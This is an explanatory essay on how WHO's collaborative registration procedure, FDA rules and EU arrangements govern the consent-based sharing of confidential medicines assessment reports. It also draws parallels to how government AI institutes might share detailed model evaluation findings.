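# Sharing confidential assessment reports with the manufacturer's consent: the medicines procedure and its use for AI evaluation findings

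## Why a second regulator wants the full report

A medicines regulator is the public authority that decides whether a company may sell a medicine in its country. Regulators call this permission registration, or marketing authorization. To get it, the company submits a dossier of data on how it makes the product and what the product did in laboratory studies and in patients. The regulator's reviewers examine the dossier, question the company and write up their evaluation in an assessment report. Inspectors visit the factories and write separate inspection reports.

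Each country makes this decision for itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) holds that countries should use medical products only after a national or regional regulator has approved them. *Collaborative Registration Procedure*, by the WHO official Azatyan (2020), traces this position to resolutions of 2010 and 2014. *Overview of Collaborative Registration Procedure* (Azatyan, 2022) reports that more than 70 percent of countries had weak regulatory systems, and that only 56 countries, or 29 percent, had reached level 3 or 4 on the scale WHO uses to grade regulators. Registration alone can take 6 to 24 months or longer, according to a Boston Consulting Group chart in Azatyan's 2020 slides.

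A medicine that European reviewers have already examined may be delayed elsewhere while reviewers there go through the same data again. They could skip much of this work if they could read the full European report, but it contains the manufacturer's trade secrets, and under WHO's procedure the second regulator receives it only if the manufacturer agrees. Government institutes that test advanced AI models hold comparable confidential findings, and other governments may want to read them for similar reasons.

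### What the full report contains and the public version leaves out

Companies arrange their data in an internationally harmonized format, the common technical document. One part covers the medicine's quality, meaning its composition, manufacture and stability in storage, another covers nonclinical studies, such as toxicity tests in animals, and a third covers clinical trials. The full assessment report is the reviewers' complete written evaluation of this material, including the confidential parts. WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), the guideline for sharing these reports, includes a model consent letter that covers all available quality, nonclinical and clinical data on the product, and all other information on its inspections and assessment.

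The assessment report adds the reviewers' reasoning, which the company's own dossier lacks. Suppose a tablet degrades faster in humid storage than the company expected. The dossier contains the measurements, but the assessment report should also show whether the reviewers noticed the problem, what they asked the company, and why they accepted the proposed shelf life anyway. A second regulator in a humid country would want to know all of that.

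Some regulators publish a version of the report without the confidential details. WHO judges that these versions normally lack the detail needed for a regulatory decision, and concludes that regulators must share detailed outcomes that include commercially sensitive data. However, WHO notes that in some jurisdictions, public reports and databases of factory compliance contain substantial summarized information, which can help regulators with fewer resources.

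WHO does not list the missing details, but its conditions for using the procedure suggest what they are. The second regulator has to establish that the product in the application is the same as the one the first regulator approved. For WHO, this means the same ingredients in the same amounts, the same manufacturing sites down to the block or unit, the same specifications for ingredients and finished product, and the same essential product information. Apart from the product information, these are largely facts that a competitor could use and that a company would want removed before publication. A reviewer with only the public version can learn that a European regulator approved a medicine, but may be unable to confirm that the application describes the same medicine.

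During its pilot, WHO found that the short summary sheet it had planned to use for each product's key quality parameters omitted data that would help regulators verify sameness. It therefore extended the template, which the company now completes and the first regulator verifies.

### Reliance and abridged review

WHO calls using another regulator's work "reliance". In the definition that Azatyan reproduces, an authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments" by another regulator or trusted institution in reaching its own decision. The regulator that uses the assessment, the relying authority, remains independent and answers for the result, so it can refuse a medicine that the first regulator approved.

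The regulator whose assessment others use is the reference authority. WHO's 2018 guideline calls it a stringent regulatory authority (SRA), defined by its ties, before 23 October 2015, to the international council that harmonizes technical requirements for medicines. The definition covers the regulators of the European Union, the United States, Japan, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. WHO is now replacing the term with "WHO-Listed Authority", which is based on an evaluation of the regulator's performance. A regulator that qualifies as a reference authority is not obliged to share anything. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) listed eight participants in the procedure: the European Medicines Agency (EMA), one of Germany's two medicines regulators, and the national regulators of Finland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom,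 Sweden, Switzerland and Australia. The list did not include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

With the full report in hand, a relying authority can conduct an abridged review, in which its staff examine only selected parts of the application. WHO leaves the extent of the checking to each authority but recommends a pragmatic approach. Reviewers first verify that the product is the same. They then concentrate on matters that depend on the country where patients will use it:

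- stability data for the local climate, if it differs from the conditions that the reference authority considered
- plans for managing the medicine's known risks
- the labelling and product information
- any "bridging report", in which the company argues that evidence gathered elsewhere applies to local patients

For everything else, WHO proposes that relying authorities adopt the reference authority's conclusions. The relying authority agrees to decide within 90 days of receiving a valid application and the confidential reports. These are calendar days in the 2018 guideline and working days on WHO's current web page, *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities*.

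Speed is only one reason to work this way. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) argues that national staff should spend their time on work that no foreign regulator can do for them, such as monitoring side effects, checking products on the local market and overseeing local factories. Roldão Santos describes the exchange of detailed reports as "informed reliance". With a detailed report, reviewers can follow the reasoning behind an approval and decide which parts of it to accept, instead of having to take the outcome on trust or repeat the assessment.

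### How the WHO procedure developed

WHO began with products it had evaluated itself. Its prequalification programme assesses medicines and vaccines so that United Nations agencies know which ones are acceptable to buy. Azatyan dates facilitated registration of prequalified vaccines to 2004 and of prequalified medicines to 2012. For vaccines, WHO shared only summary protocols and sample test results in 2004–2005. According to Azatyan's 2020 slides, it first shared reports of the assessment process in 2011–2012, to help 26 African countries register the meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac.

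In 2015 WHO extended the idea to reports written by other regulators. A pilot document, WHO's *Example of information included in the list of participating SRAs* (2015), is dated 5 February. The first reference authorities were EMA and the UK regulator, and 20 African regulators took part as recipients. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, WHO sought companies that could provide full assessment and inspection reports from EMA, the FDA or similar regulators. The 2018 guideline set out the collaborative registration procedure (CRP) for products that reference authorities have approved. By November 2025 regulators had signed 68 agreements to take part, covering 65 countries and the Caribbean Community.

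The procedure depends on full reports, and some prequalified products could not use it because WHO had no full report to share. WHO had prequalified these products largely on the basis of a reference authority's approval, without fully assessing them itself. In March 2025, WHO opened a pilot route for them through its *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025), on condition that the reference authority supplies its unredacted reports. Unredacted reports retain all commercial, financial and trade secret information, although personal data may be removed.

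### Two interests in one document

The manufacturer owns the data discussed in an assessment report, and the reference authority owns the report itself, which its reviewers wrote. WHO treats these two claims separately in its model letters. In one letter, the manufacturer consents to the authority sharing information about the product. In another, the manufacturer asks the authority for permission to share the authority's own non-public documents.

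Either party can therefore hold up the exchange, and their concerns may differ. A manufacturer will worry mainly about competitors. EMA does not object to companies using its final reports to support applications abroad, but requires them to remove personal information first.

The arrangement is simpler for products that WHO has fully assessed itself. WHO wrote the report, so it needs only the company's permission, which the company gives on a separate form for each country, as WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* explains. If another regulator wrote the report, WHO also needs that regulator's permission to pass it on. Under the March 2025 pilot, the reference authority must agree in writing to share its unredacted reports with WHO and must also authorize WHO to send them to participating countries. The distinction between permission to receive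 a report and permission to forward it becomes important for AI findings.

### What an AI institute does and what it finds out

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the tasks of evaluating advanced AI systems, conducting safety research and exchanging information with other bodies at home and abroad. AISI is not a regulator. The paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and did not make the institute responsible for release decisions. It also committed the institute to sharing the outcomes of its evaluations with other countries where developers will deploy the models, if it can do so "safely, securely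 and appropriately".

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under the institute's earlier name, describes four main evaluation methods. The institute used them on publicly available models and, by agreement with companies, on models before release.

| Method | What the testers do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Put sets of questions and longer tasks to the model; a second model grades the answers against experts' marking criteria | Do not mirror real use; cannot support strong claims on their own |
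| Agent tasks | Give the model software tools and a task of many steps, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system | Testers have yet to settle whether to prefer narrow tasks or realistic, open-ended ones |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists probe the model in conversation, following a set scenario or pursuing a broad goal | Labour-intensive; testers usually try each scenario only once |
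| Human uplift studies | Compare how well people perform a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search | Slow, and impractical for every capability of concern |

This work produces far more material than an institute publishes. The detailed findings include the tasks, the scores on each, transcripts of what the model did, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities, and any weaknesses they found in its safeguards. A public blog post may report the main scores and conclusions. The developer writes a system card to accompany a model's release, and it mainly describes the developer's own tests and safeguards, sometimes with a short account of what outside testers found. A government that has only these two documents is in roughly the same position as a medicines regulator that has only the public assessment report.

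The missing detail affects how far a second regulator can rely on a result. Testers may get more out of a model by rewording instructions, supplying better tools or training it further on the task. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a determined user could achieve. If a public summary reports that a model failed to complete a simulated cyberattack, a second institute cannot easily tell without the transcripts and methods whether the model lacked the ability or the first institute's testers ran out of time.

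The same details are sensitive for more than one reason. The AI Security Institute distinguishes commercial information about unreleased models from information on how people could misuse a model or remove its safeguards. It restricted access to named groups of staff who needed to know, and gave code names to the main companies and to individual pre-release tests. It also did not want to reveal its full testing methods to the developers.

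The two interests in a medicines report thus have rough counterparts in AI. The developer has a claim on the information about its model, and the institute has a claim on its methods and written findings. The parallel is weaker for hazardous information, meaning findings that could help someone cause harm if they leaked. A manufacturer can reasonably accept the commercial risk of disclosing its own trade secrets. A developer's consent does much less to settle whether an institute should send abroad a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, because a leak would endanger people who have not consented.

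Would AI developers let an institute pass its detailed findings to other governments, and on what confidentiality terms? The medicines procedure offers a tested model for both consent and confidentiality, but the incentives differ. A medicine needs approval in each country, and Azatyan describes the procedure as an exchange in which the company lets regulators see confidential information and gets a faster registration. Most countries require no approval before people use an AI model, so a developer that refuses to share usually faces no extra delay in entering a market, and a government that receives the findings usually has no application to decide.

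## What the WHO consent forms and confidentiality agreements say

WHO's 2018 guideline supplies a set of model letters and agreements, and in most of them one party makes a promise or a request to another. The company, the two regulators and WHO never sign a common contract, so whether a report stays confidential depends on how well these documents fit together.

| Form | Who signs | Who receives it | Content |
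|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1 | Relying authority | WHO | Undertaking on confidentiality and deadlines |
| Appendix 3A | Manufacturer | Reference authority | Consent to share confidential information on one product with named recipients |
| Appendix 3B | Manufacturer | Reference authority | Request for permission to share the authority's own reports |
| Appendix 4 | Manufacturer, then reference authority | Relying authority | Summary of the product's key quality data |
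| Appendix 7 | Manufacturer | Relying authority | Declaration that the product is the same and the reports are complete |
| Appendix 8 | Manufacturer and WHO | Each other | Confidentiality agreement |
| Appendix 9 | Manufacturer | WHO | Notice of the relying authority's decision |

The relying authority signs its undertaking once, when it joins, and WHO archives it. The manufacturer writes new versions of most of the other letters for each product.

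### The manufacturer's consent letter

Suppose a company has EMA's approval for a tablet and wants to sell it in Ghana and Zambia, which both take part in the procedure. The company first checks the conditions on which EMA shares its reports. WHO recommends that the company also ask the regulators in both countries whether they would use the procedure for this tablet. The company then sends EMA the consent letter, Appendix 3A.

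In the letter, the company authorizes EMA to share information about the tablet only with a contact person at each named relying authority and at WHO, and only for the procedure. The company acknowledges that the information may include trade secrets and allows EMA to send it without deletions. A regulator needs this permission where national law would otherwise stop it from disclosing trade secrets, as US law generally does.

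The letter limits who may receive information and for what purpose, but it covers more than the data on the product. It also covers any other document that the relying authority or WHO "reasonably" requests during the evaluation. The company therefore consents to some disclosures before anyone has asked for them, so the reference authority does not need a new signature for each request.

The company also agrees to hold the reference authority harmless for any injury that the sharing causes. For example, if a competitor obtains the report and the company loses money, the company may not recover the loss from EMA. A reference authority gains little from sending its reports abroad, so it has good reason to want this protection. The promise applies only to sharing under the terms of the letter, so it would probably not protect an authority that sent the report to someone the letter does not name.

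The model letter has no end date and no clause on revoking consent. WHO leaves the exact wording to the company and the reference authority, so they could add both.

### The reference authority's permission

EMA owns its report, so the company may also need EMA's agreement. The company requests this with Appendix 3B, which lists the final inspection reports, the assessment reports and any other EMA documents that the procedure may require. Each reference authority notifies WHO of the conditions on which it shares reports, and WHO promised to publish them. The guideline gives EMA's conditions at the time as an example, but WHO supplies no model reply to the company's request.

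EMA answers such a request with a "no objection statement", normally within 10 days. The company must specify every relying authority that will receive the reports. A company that has named Ghana and Zambia would presumably need another statement before sending the reports to Kenya. The company must also remove personal information from the documents before sharing them.

EMA's other conditions limit how much work the procedure can create for it:

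- EMA expects few requests to confirm that a report is authentic. If the company has agreed, EMA can respond by sending the full assessment report directly to the relying authority.
- For inspection reports, the company forwards the latest version. A relying authority that doubts it may have to contact the regulator of the EU member state concerned.
- EMA may explain the scientific reasons for an approval in exceptional cases, but only if WHO or the relying authority asks. It does not accept such requests from the manufacturer.
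- EMA suggested that the procedure concentrate on first applications, although it supports the manufacturer's duty to tell national regulators about major later changes.

EMA's current web page, *WHO collaborative procedure for registering medicines through reliance*, describes the same basic arrangement. EMA becomes involved only when a company asks, and companies still use Appendices 3A, 3B, 4 and 8.

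WHO asks the reference authority to supply its reports within 30 days of the company's request, and to verify in the same period the quality summary (Appendix 4) that the company has filled in. The public part of the form contains the tablet's description, storage conditions, shelf life and place of manufacture. The confidential part contains the suppliers of the active ingredient, the exact composition, the batch sizes and the test specifications. The company must also list any differences between the European tablet and the one it is offering abroad. The reference authority does not verify that list, and the relying authority has to judge the differences itself.

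### The application and what the company may hide

The company has 90 days from receiving EMA's documents to apply in Ghana and Zambia. For a new medicine, it can submit summaries instead of the full reports of animal studies and clinical trials. WHO says this makes the files manageable and reduces the unnecessary circulation of commercially sensitive data. The company must supply the full data if a relying authority asks. Until then, the reviewers in Ghana may be reading EMA's evaluation of trial reports they do not have.

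Each application includes the declaration in Appendix 7, in which the company certifies that the tablet is identical to the one EMA approved, apart from any exceptions it lists, and that the assessment and inspection reports are complete. If the company has withheld anything, it must state the nature and scope of the missing data and the reason. It also agrees to tell the relying authority about later regulatory action, including a suspension of the European approval. Where WHO is assisting, the company authorizes the relying authority to discuss confidential information about the product with WHO, so the consent covers information sent in both directions.

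The forms are inconsistent on whether a company may withhold parts of a report. In the consent letter, the company allows the reference authority to send the reports without deleting trade secrets. But in the list of documents for an application, WHO tells the company and the authority to agree beforehand on the content of the shared report. They may mask sentences that refer to highly confidential or highly sensitive information, or that are unrelated to the product assessment, if this is "fully justified". WHO does not specify who decides whether the justification is good enough.

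The same list states a preference for public reports, on the grounds that they contain all useful information except what would give a competitor an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the guideline's introduction, where WHO says that public versions normally lack the detail needed for a decision.

A cautious company could therefore follow the 2018 guideline and still send a report with important passages blacked out, provided that it declared the redactions. The relying authority would know what kind of information was missing. It could then ask for that information, because the company has promised to answer such requests, or return to an ordinary review. WHO's more recent description of the procedure, by Roldão Santos, leaves less room for masking because it specifies unredacted assessment and inspection reports.

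The report's route has also changed. In the 2018 text, the company normally includes EMA's reports in its application, and a relying authority that suspects an alteration can ask EMA for confirmation. WHO now collects the reports from the reference authority and the company and releases them to the relying authority's contact persons through a secure web platform. The relying authority therefore has less need to check a report's authenticity, at least if WHO received it directly from the reference authority.

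### What the relying authority promises

The regulators in Ghana and Zambia have 30 days to check the application and decide whether to use the procedure for it. If they do, WHO's *Agreement of the national regulatory authority to participate in the collaborative procedure* (2018), the stand-alone version of Appendix 1, governs their conduct. It covers the application dossier, the full reports, and all later information about product changes or actions by the reference authority.

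The relying authority's central promise is to use the information only to assess and register that product in its own country, and for any regulatory work on it after registration. It agrees to make "no other use" of the information. Ghana's reviewers could not, for example, consult EMA's report on this tablet while assessing a competitor's version of it.

The authority may disclose the information only to people who need it for this purpose and who have accepted confidentiality duties at least as strict as its own. An outside expert must also give an undertaking before seeing the report. Because the permitted purpose is registration in one country, Ghana could not pass the report to a neighbouring regulator that wanted to know how Ghana had reached its decision, unless the manufacturer's consent named that regulator. Governments that exchange AI test findings would likewise have to settle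 whether a recipient may brief an ally.

The duty of confidentiality does not cover information that is already public or becomes public through no fault of the authority. It also does not apply where a law requires disclosure, for instance after a successful request under a freedom of information act. In that case the authority must immediately notify the company and the reference authority and give them an adequate opportunity to object or request confidential treatment. The authority does not promise that an objection will succeed, and could hardly do so, since an agreement cannot exempt a regulator from its national law.

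When the purpose ends, the authority must stop using the information and promptly destroy it, except for material it has archived under its own rules. The duty of confidentiality has no time limit. The archive exception is practical because a regulator may have to defend its decision years later, but it can leave a complete copy of the information in a government archive.

The undertaking contains almost nothing on security measures. The authority warrants that it has "adequate procedures" to meet its obligations but does not have to describe them. The undertaking sets no rules on encryption or storage and gives WHO no right to inspect. It does not expressly require the authority to report a leak, but the authority must promptly inform WHO of any circumstances that may affect how it carries out the agreement, which would presumably include a serious leak.

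The authority also promises to decide within 90 calendar days of having both a valid application and access to the confidential information, so late delivery of the report does not put it in breach. The 90-day period pauses while the company supplies missing documents or answers questions. An authority that misses the deadline must explain why, but the application is not automatically approved.

WHO's newer limit of 90 working days is 18 weeks, or 126 calendar days, before adding public holidays. For later changes to the product, Roldão Santos gives 30 working days, where the 2018 text has 30 calendar days. The 2018 undertaking specifies calendar days, and the parties can change it only by written agreement, so a regulator that signed the 2018 form and has not amended it is still formally committed to the shorter period.

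### WHO's agreement with the manufacturer

WHO also handles the report, so the company needs WHO's promise to keep it confidential. New applicants sign a confidentiality agreement with WHO at the start of the procedure, based on the model in Appendix 8. The company must mark written information it supplies directly to WHO as confidential and confirm any oral disclosures in a written summary within 30 days. Information that reaches WHO through a reference authority needs no marking.

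WHO promises to use the information only for the procedure and to restrict it to people who need it. It may share the information with third parties working with it on the procedure, including its member states' regulators, if they have accepted similar duties. This permission is not limited to the authorities that the manufacturer has named, although the consent letter is. A company would doubtless argue that WHO must respect the narrower list, but Appendix 8 does not refer to it. A careful company would name the authorities in both documents.

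WHO's duties last five years from the date of each disclosure, but the relying authority's have no end date. The difference is odd, because both hold the same report. A medicine can stay on the market for much longer than five years, and details of its manufacture may stay valuable throughout. WHO also has more exceptions than the relying authority. It may use information that it already held, developed independently, or received lawfully from someone else.

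Once the procedure is complete, WHO must stop using the information and, if the company asks in writing, return any of it that WHO received in tangible form. WHO may keep one copy to check what obligations remain.

### After the decision

The company tells WHO the outcome on Appendix 9, including whether the relying authority departed from the reference authority's decision. The exchange of reports then continues for as long as the product is registered under the procedure. If EMA approves a relevant change to the tablet, such as a new factory, the company must submit the change to Ghana and Zambia within 30 calendar days, along with any EMA assessment report on it. Without these updates, the tablets on sale in Ghana could gradually come to differ from the ones EMA assessed.

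If every party takes all the time allowed under the 2018 text, 240 calendar days pass between the company's request for EMA's reports and the decision: 30 for EMA, 90 for the company to prepare the application, 30 for the relying authority to accept it and 90 for the review. Time spent answering questions is extra. The company can shorten the 90 days of preparation. With the newer limit of 90 working days, the total rises to about 276 calendar days.

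### When WHO wrote the report itself

A separate procedure (WHO, 2016) covers products that WHO has fully assessed itself. Once WHO receives the company's consent form for a country, it has 30 calendar days to give that country's regulator the most recent assessment, inspection and laboratory reports. The company also allows WHO to discuss these reports freely with the regulator.

WHO fixed the wording of these forms, so the regulator's agreement and the company's consent must reach WHO "without any change in their content". By contrast, under the 2018 guideline each company can negotiate the consent letter with each reference authority. WHO's forms apply the same terms to every product, which makes it easier for a regulator to know what it may do with a report.

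The 2016 procedure is also stricter than the 2018 guideline about individual staff. Each regulator nominates up to three contact persons, or more if it can justify the request. Each contact person signs a personal undertaking before receiving a secret access code for the website that holds the reports, and may not share the code. Their access ends automatically when they leave the regulator or someone replaces them, but their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. The 2018 guideline also requires a regulator to designate contact persons but contains no comparable form for them to sign.

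WHO is also firmer on deadlines here. The limit is again 90 calendar days, but WHO states that regulators should normally decide within 60 and take longer only if the fixed dates of committee meetings require it. If a regulator exceeds 90 days without a valid reason, WHO can raise the matter with the regulator's head. The regulator reports its decision to WHO, with reasons for any departure from WHO's conclusions, whereas in the 2018 procedure the company provides this information.

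A manufacturer's consent may not be enough to release everything in a report, because some of the data can belong to neither WHO nor the manufacturer. For example, a firm that supplies an active ingredient may disclose part of its manufacturing process to regulators but not to the company that makes the tablets. WHO does not share this "closed part" of the supplier's file unless the supplier also agrees. Similarly, under the 2018 guideline, a reference authority needs the consent of whoever owns the data.

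### Who can refuse

The manufacturer can prevent an exchange by declining to use the procedure, leaving a country off the consent letter, or refusing to sign, and WHO does not ask for its reasons. The reference authority can also decline, since participation is voluntary. Even after joining, it sets its own conditions and can withhold its statement of no objection for a particular country. A supplier can withhold the part of the file that it owns.

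The relying authority can decline the procedure in its first 30 days. After that, either the authority or the company can switch to the ordinary route if they inform the other parties. The authority can also use the report and still reject the medicine.

Under the 2018 text, WHO facilitates exchanges and has no stated power to veto them. In practice it has become harder to bypass, because reports are now shared through its platform and a new applicant must first conclude the confidentiality agreement. A disagreement over the terms of that agreement could therefore delay the report.

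The procedure gives a relying authority no right to a report that the manufacturer or the reference authority withholds. The relying authority can still examine the manufacturer's own data in an ordinary review, which usually takes longer. This likely delay is the only pressure the procedure puts on a manufacturer to consent.

### If the manufacturer withdraws consent

WHO's 2016 procedure states that a company may leave at any time by informing WHO and the regulators in writing. The 2018 guideline implies the same right through the relying authority's undertaking, under which the purpose of sharing the information is complete once the company stops participating for that product. The authority must then stop using the information and destroy whatever it has not archived.

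The effect depends on timing. If Zambia's reviewers are still assessing the tablet, they lose the use of EMA's report and would have to continue with an ordinary review or close the application. If Zambia has already registered the tablet, nothing in the forms cancels the registration, even though the regulator could no longer use the report on which it based its approval. WHO could have discouraged this by requiring the company to let the regulator use the report for as long as the registration lasts, but the 2018 forms contain no such condition.

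Under the undertaking, the relying authority's right to use the report also ends if the product "ceases to be authorized" by the reference authority. If EMA withdrew its approval because the tablet damaged some patients' livers, the regulator in Ghana would want to reread EMA's evaluation to see what was known about the risk. Read literally, the undertaking would require it to stop using the report. The definition of the purpose does include regulatory work after registration, and a sensible regulator would probably rely on that, but the drafting leaves the conflict unresolved. A similar clause would be a poor choice for an agreement on AI findings, since governments would most want to consult an evaluation after a developer had withdrawn a model for safety reasons.

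### If someone leaks the report

The forms set no penalty for a leak. The relying authority's 2018 undertaking contains no fine, no formula for damages and no procedure for settling disputes. WHO could presumably stop sending reports to an authority that breached the undertaking, but the form does not provide for this.

A company that suffered a loss would have few remedies. It has agreed not to hold the reference authority liable for sharing within the terms of the consent letter. In its undertaking, the relying authority acknowledges that the information belongs to the company, but the company does not sign the undertaking, and only WHO and the relying authority can amend it. Ghanaian law would determine whether the company could enforce the undertaking in a court in Ghana. WHO cites national legislation as an additional safeguard, which probably does more than the form to deter an official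 from selling a trade secret.

The company has a contract with WHO that sets out how to settle disputes. Swiss law fills any gaps in its terms. If the parties cannot settle a dispute amicably, they go to conciliation and then to arbitration, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce unless they agree on others. They must accept the arbitrators' decision as final. But WHO keeps its privileges and immunities as an international organization and does not submit to any national court. A company that won an award might therefore be unable to enforce it through the courts if WHO did not pay.

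In WHO's 2016 procedure, regulators and their contact persons agree to arbitration under United Nations rules. An official who passed on an access code could in principle face a claim personally. This agreement, too, is with WHO, so a company whose trade secret was disclosed would have to persuade WHO to bring the case.

The manufacturer's most practical sanction is to leave a regulator it no longer trusts off its next consent letter, since it chooses the recipients for each product. Other companies can do the same, so a regulator that expects many future applications has a strong reason to be careful. Exclusion would do less to protect hazardous AI findings, because it could not undo the publication of a method for defeating a model's safeguards.

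### The 2025 guideline and the 2026 drafts

WHO has published more guidance since 2018, but most of it concerns how regulators should run the procedure. *WHO consults on collaborative registration procedures guideline* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported on a draft update to good-practice advice from 2019. WHO's expert committee on pharmaceutical standards later recommended the new version for implementation, and WHO published it in April 2025 as Annex 7 of Technical Report Series 1060.

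ECA's *WHO*, a news item for the pharmaceutical industry, lists the contents of the 2025 guideline. Its appendices cover information for applicants, how to conduct a verification or abridged review, extra items for the checklist that staff use to screen applications, and a model letter for approving later changes. None is a consent letter or a confidentiality agreement, so the guideline appears to supplement the 2018 forms without replacing them. This fits with EMA's continued use of those forms.

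The next annex in the same series extends the approach to prequalified vector control products, such as insecticides against disease-carrying mosquitoes. Its appendices again include an agreement for the regulator, an undertaking for its contact persons and a consent form for the company. WHO evidently thought the 2016 arrangement was sound enough to reuse for a different kind of product.

The 2018 forms may not remain in use for long. *《更新》【参考】 WHO/パブコメ用作業文書4点* (2026), a notice on the Japanese industry website GMP Platform, lists two relevant working documents that WHO released for public comment in June 2026. One covers collaboration between WHO and national regulators in accelerated registration. The other sets out a new collaborative procedure for medicines approved by WHO-Listed Authorities.

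## Laws that make consent necessary, and sharing without it

A reference authority's own law determines whether it may send a report abroad without the company's consent. American and European law both protect the confidential information in an assessment report, but American law more often requires the company's consent before another regulator can read it.

### What US law allows

Two US statutes protect the secrets that companies give to FDA. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal officials generally, and section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects information on manufacturing methods and processes. FDA (1995) named both among the laws behind its disclosure rules. *Confidentiality*, a chapter of FDA's procedures manual, warns US state officials who receive FDA documents that a breach can be a crime.

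Once FDA has properly given a record to one member of the public, it must make the record available to everyone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015) gives foreign officials the same status as members of the public unless an exception applies. Without one, FDA could not send a review to Ghana's regulator and still withhold it from the manufacturer's competitors.

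The main exception, which FDA created in November 1993, allows the agency to share confidential commercial information with a foreign regulator without having to release it to everyone else. This includes information that FDA's reviewers have put into their own reports. The Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization* reported that manufacturers and their associations sent 18 of the 22 comments on the proposed rule. In response, FDA described the safeguards more explicitly and stressed that the rule was not mainly about trade secrets.

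Before FDA shares a company's confidential information with a foreign regulator, the regulator must state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. FDA can then share the information if the company consents in writing. FDA can also share information on a product's safety, efficacy or quality without the company's consent if it decides that giving it to the foreign government would serve public health.

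Manufacturing trade secrets have stronger protection. FDA generally needs express written authorization from whoever submitted them, and a public health finding is not enough.

| Information | Recipient | Must the company agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential commercial information | Foreign regulator that has given the written undertakings | No, if FDA finds that sharing serves public health |
| Manufacturing trade secrets in an ordinary review | Foreign regulator | Yes |
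| Trade secrets concerning a factory inspection | Government that FDA has certified | No, if that government has authority to obtain the information itself |
| Trade secrets concerning a drug with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death | Government that FDA has certified | No, if FDA shares them for an investigation or to alert the government that it may need one |

A full assessment report usually contains both kinds of information. FDA could decide on its own to send much of a review abroad, but it would have to remove the manufacturing secrets or get the company's consent to share them. The relying authority may need those secrets to check that the product is the same.

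Congress added the exceptions for certified governments in 2012, in section 708(c) of the Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*). FDA's Commissioner must certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and may not delegate that decision. The foreign government must also sign a confidentiality agreement and use any inspection information only for civil regulatory purposes. Neither exception covers the routine review of a new medicine that nobody suspects of causing harm.

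A foreign reviewer can see trade secrets from an ordinary review without the company's consent only by travelling to FDA. The reviewer must be taking part in a joint review or long-term training programme that requires access to the secrets. FDA keeps physical control of the documents, and the reviewer signs a confidentiality commitment and declares no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. A similar arrangement could suit AI findings that are too hazardous to send abroad, since the host institute would keep every copy.

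The regulation contains little on security for documents that leave the agency. FDA's agreements with its own contractors must, where appropriate, include provisions on physical storage, copying, destruction and how long the contractor may keep the information, but FDA's rule on foreign regulators has no such list.

WHO is in a less certain position than a national regulator. FDA's *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (2000) extended the rule to international organizations. According to an archived FDA summary, they may receive confidential commercial information only with the consent of whoever submitted it. The regulation does not contain this restriction. It defines foreign officials to include staff of international organizations, and adds only that both the organization and the individual must give the undertakings. A cautious FDA official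 would presumably follow the summary and ask the company for consent.

### What a confidentiality commitment permits

FDA records a foreign regulator's promises in a document it calls a confidentiality commitment. According to FDA's *International Arrangements*, the agency cannot share non-public information without one, but a commitment never obliges either side to share. One commitment covers many products, so the two regulators do not have to exchange new promises for each medicine. FDA must still obtain the company's consent if the law requires it.

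Getting that consent each time was evidently a burden. The Tan Sheet's *FDA May Seek Industry's Blanket Consent For Trade Secret Info Release* reported that FDA was asking companies for consent case by case before sharing commercial information or trade secrets with foreign governments. Merton Smith, who handled international agreements at the agency, told a public meeting that FDA was looking for alternatives.

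FDA and the European Union had exchanged confidential information since 2003, but Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union* explained that FDA could not share full inspection reports under the earlier arrangements. PharmTech (2017) dated the announcement of a new commitment to 23 August 2017. By then the Commissioner had certified both EMA and the European Commission's health directorate under the 2012 law. Under this standing commitment, FDA may now give them certain types of trade secret, including those in inspection reports, if they ask and FDA agrees.

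In its statement, FDA promises not to disclose European information publicly unless the owner authorizes it in writing or the EU side confirms in writing that the information is no longer confidential. The European statement is more qualified because EU law gives the public a right of access to official documents. If someone requests FDA's information, EMA and the Commission will rely "in good faith" on any appropriate exception in that law. The exceptions protect commercial interests, among other things, but the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what they mean.

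FDA cannot guarantee complete secrecy either. The 2012 law lets it refuse freedom of information requests for certain drug information, such as inspection findings, that a foreign government supplied in confidence under a written agreement. If the agreement sets no period, this protection lasts 36 months, although other legal protections continue to apply. FDA cannot use it to withhold information from Congress or to defy a US court order.

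The EU commitment is more permissive about onward sharing than the undertaking that relying authorities give to WHO. EMA and the Commission may pass FDA's information to the regulator of an EU member state that has its own equivalent arrangement with FDA. If the information includes trade secrets, they must promptly tell FDA they have shared it. EMA may also continue sharing other confidential information with member states that do not yet have such an arrangement. The commitment creates no legal rights or obligations, so a company whose secrets leaked probably could not sue under it.

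### The European rules

European regulators can share whole assessment reports without asking the company each time if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient. EMA's *Cooperative Models Between Regulators and Regulated Stakeholders*, a set of slides, states that EU agencies can then exchange unredacted reports "without further bureaucracy". Without such an arrangement, the company can give the report to the foreign regulator itself. EMA noted that Canada, Mexico, Singapore and Switzerland provided for the use of EU reports in their legislation or guidelines.

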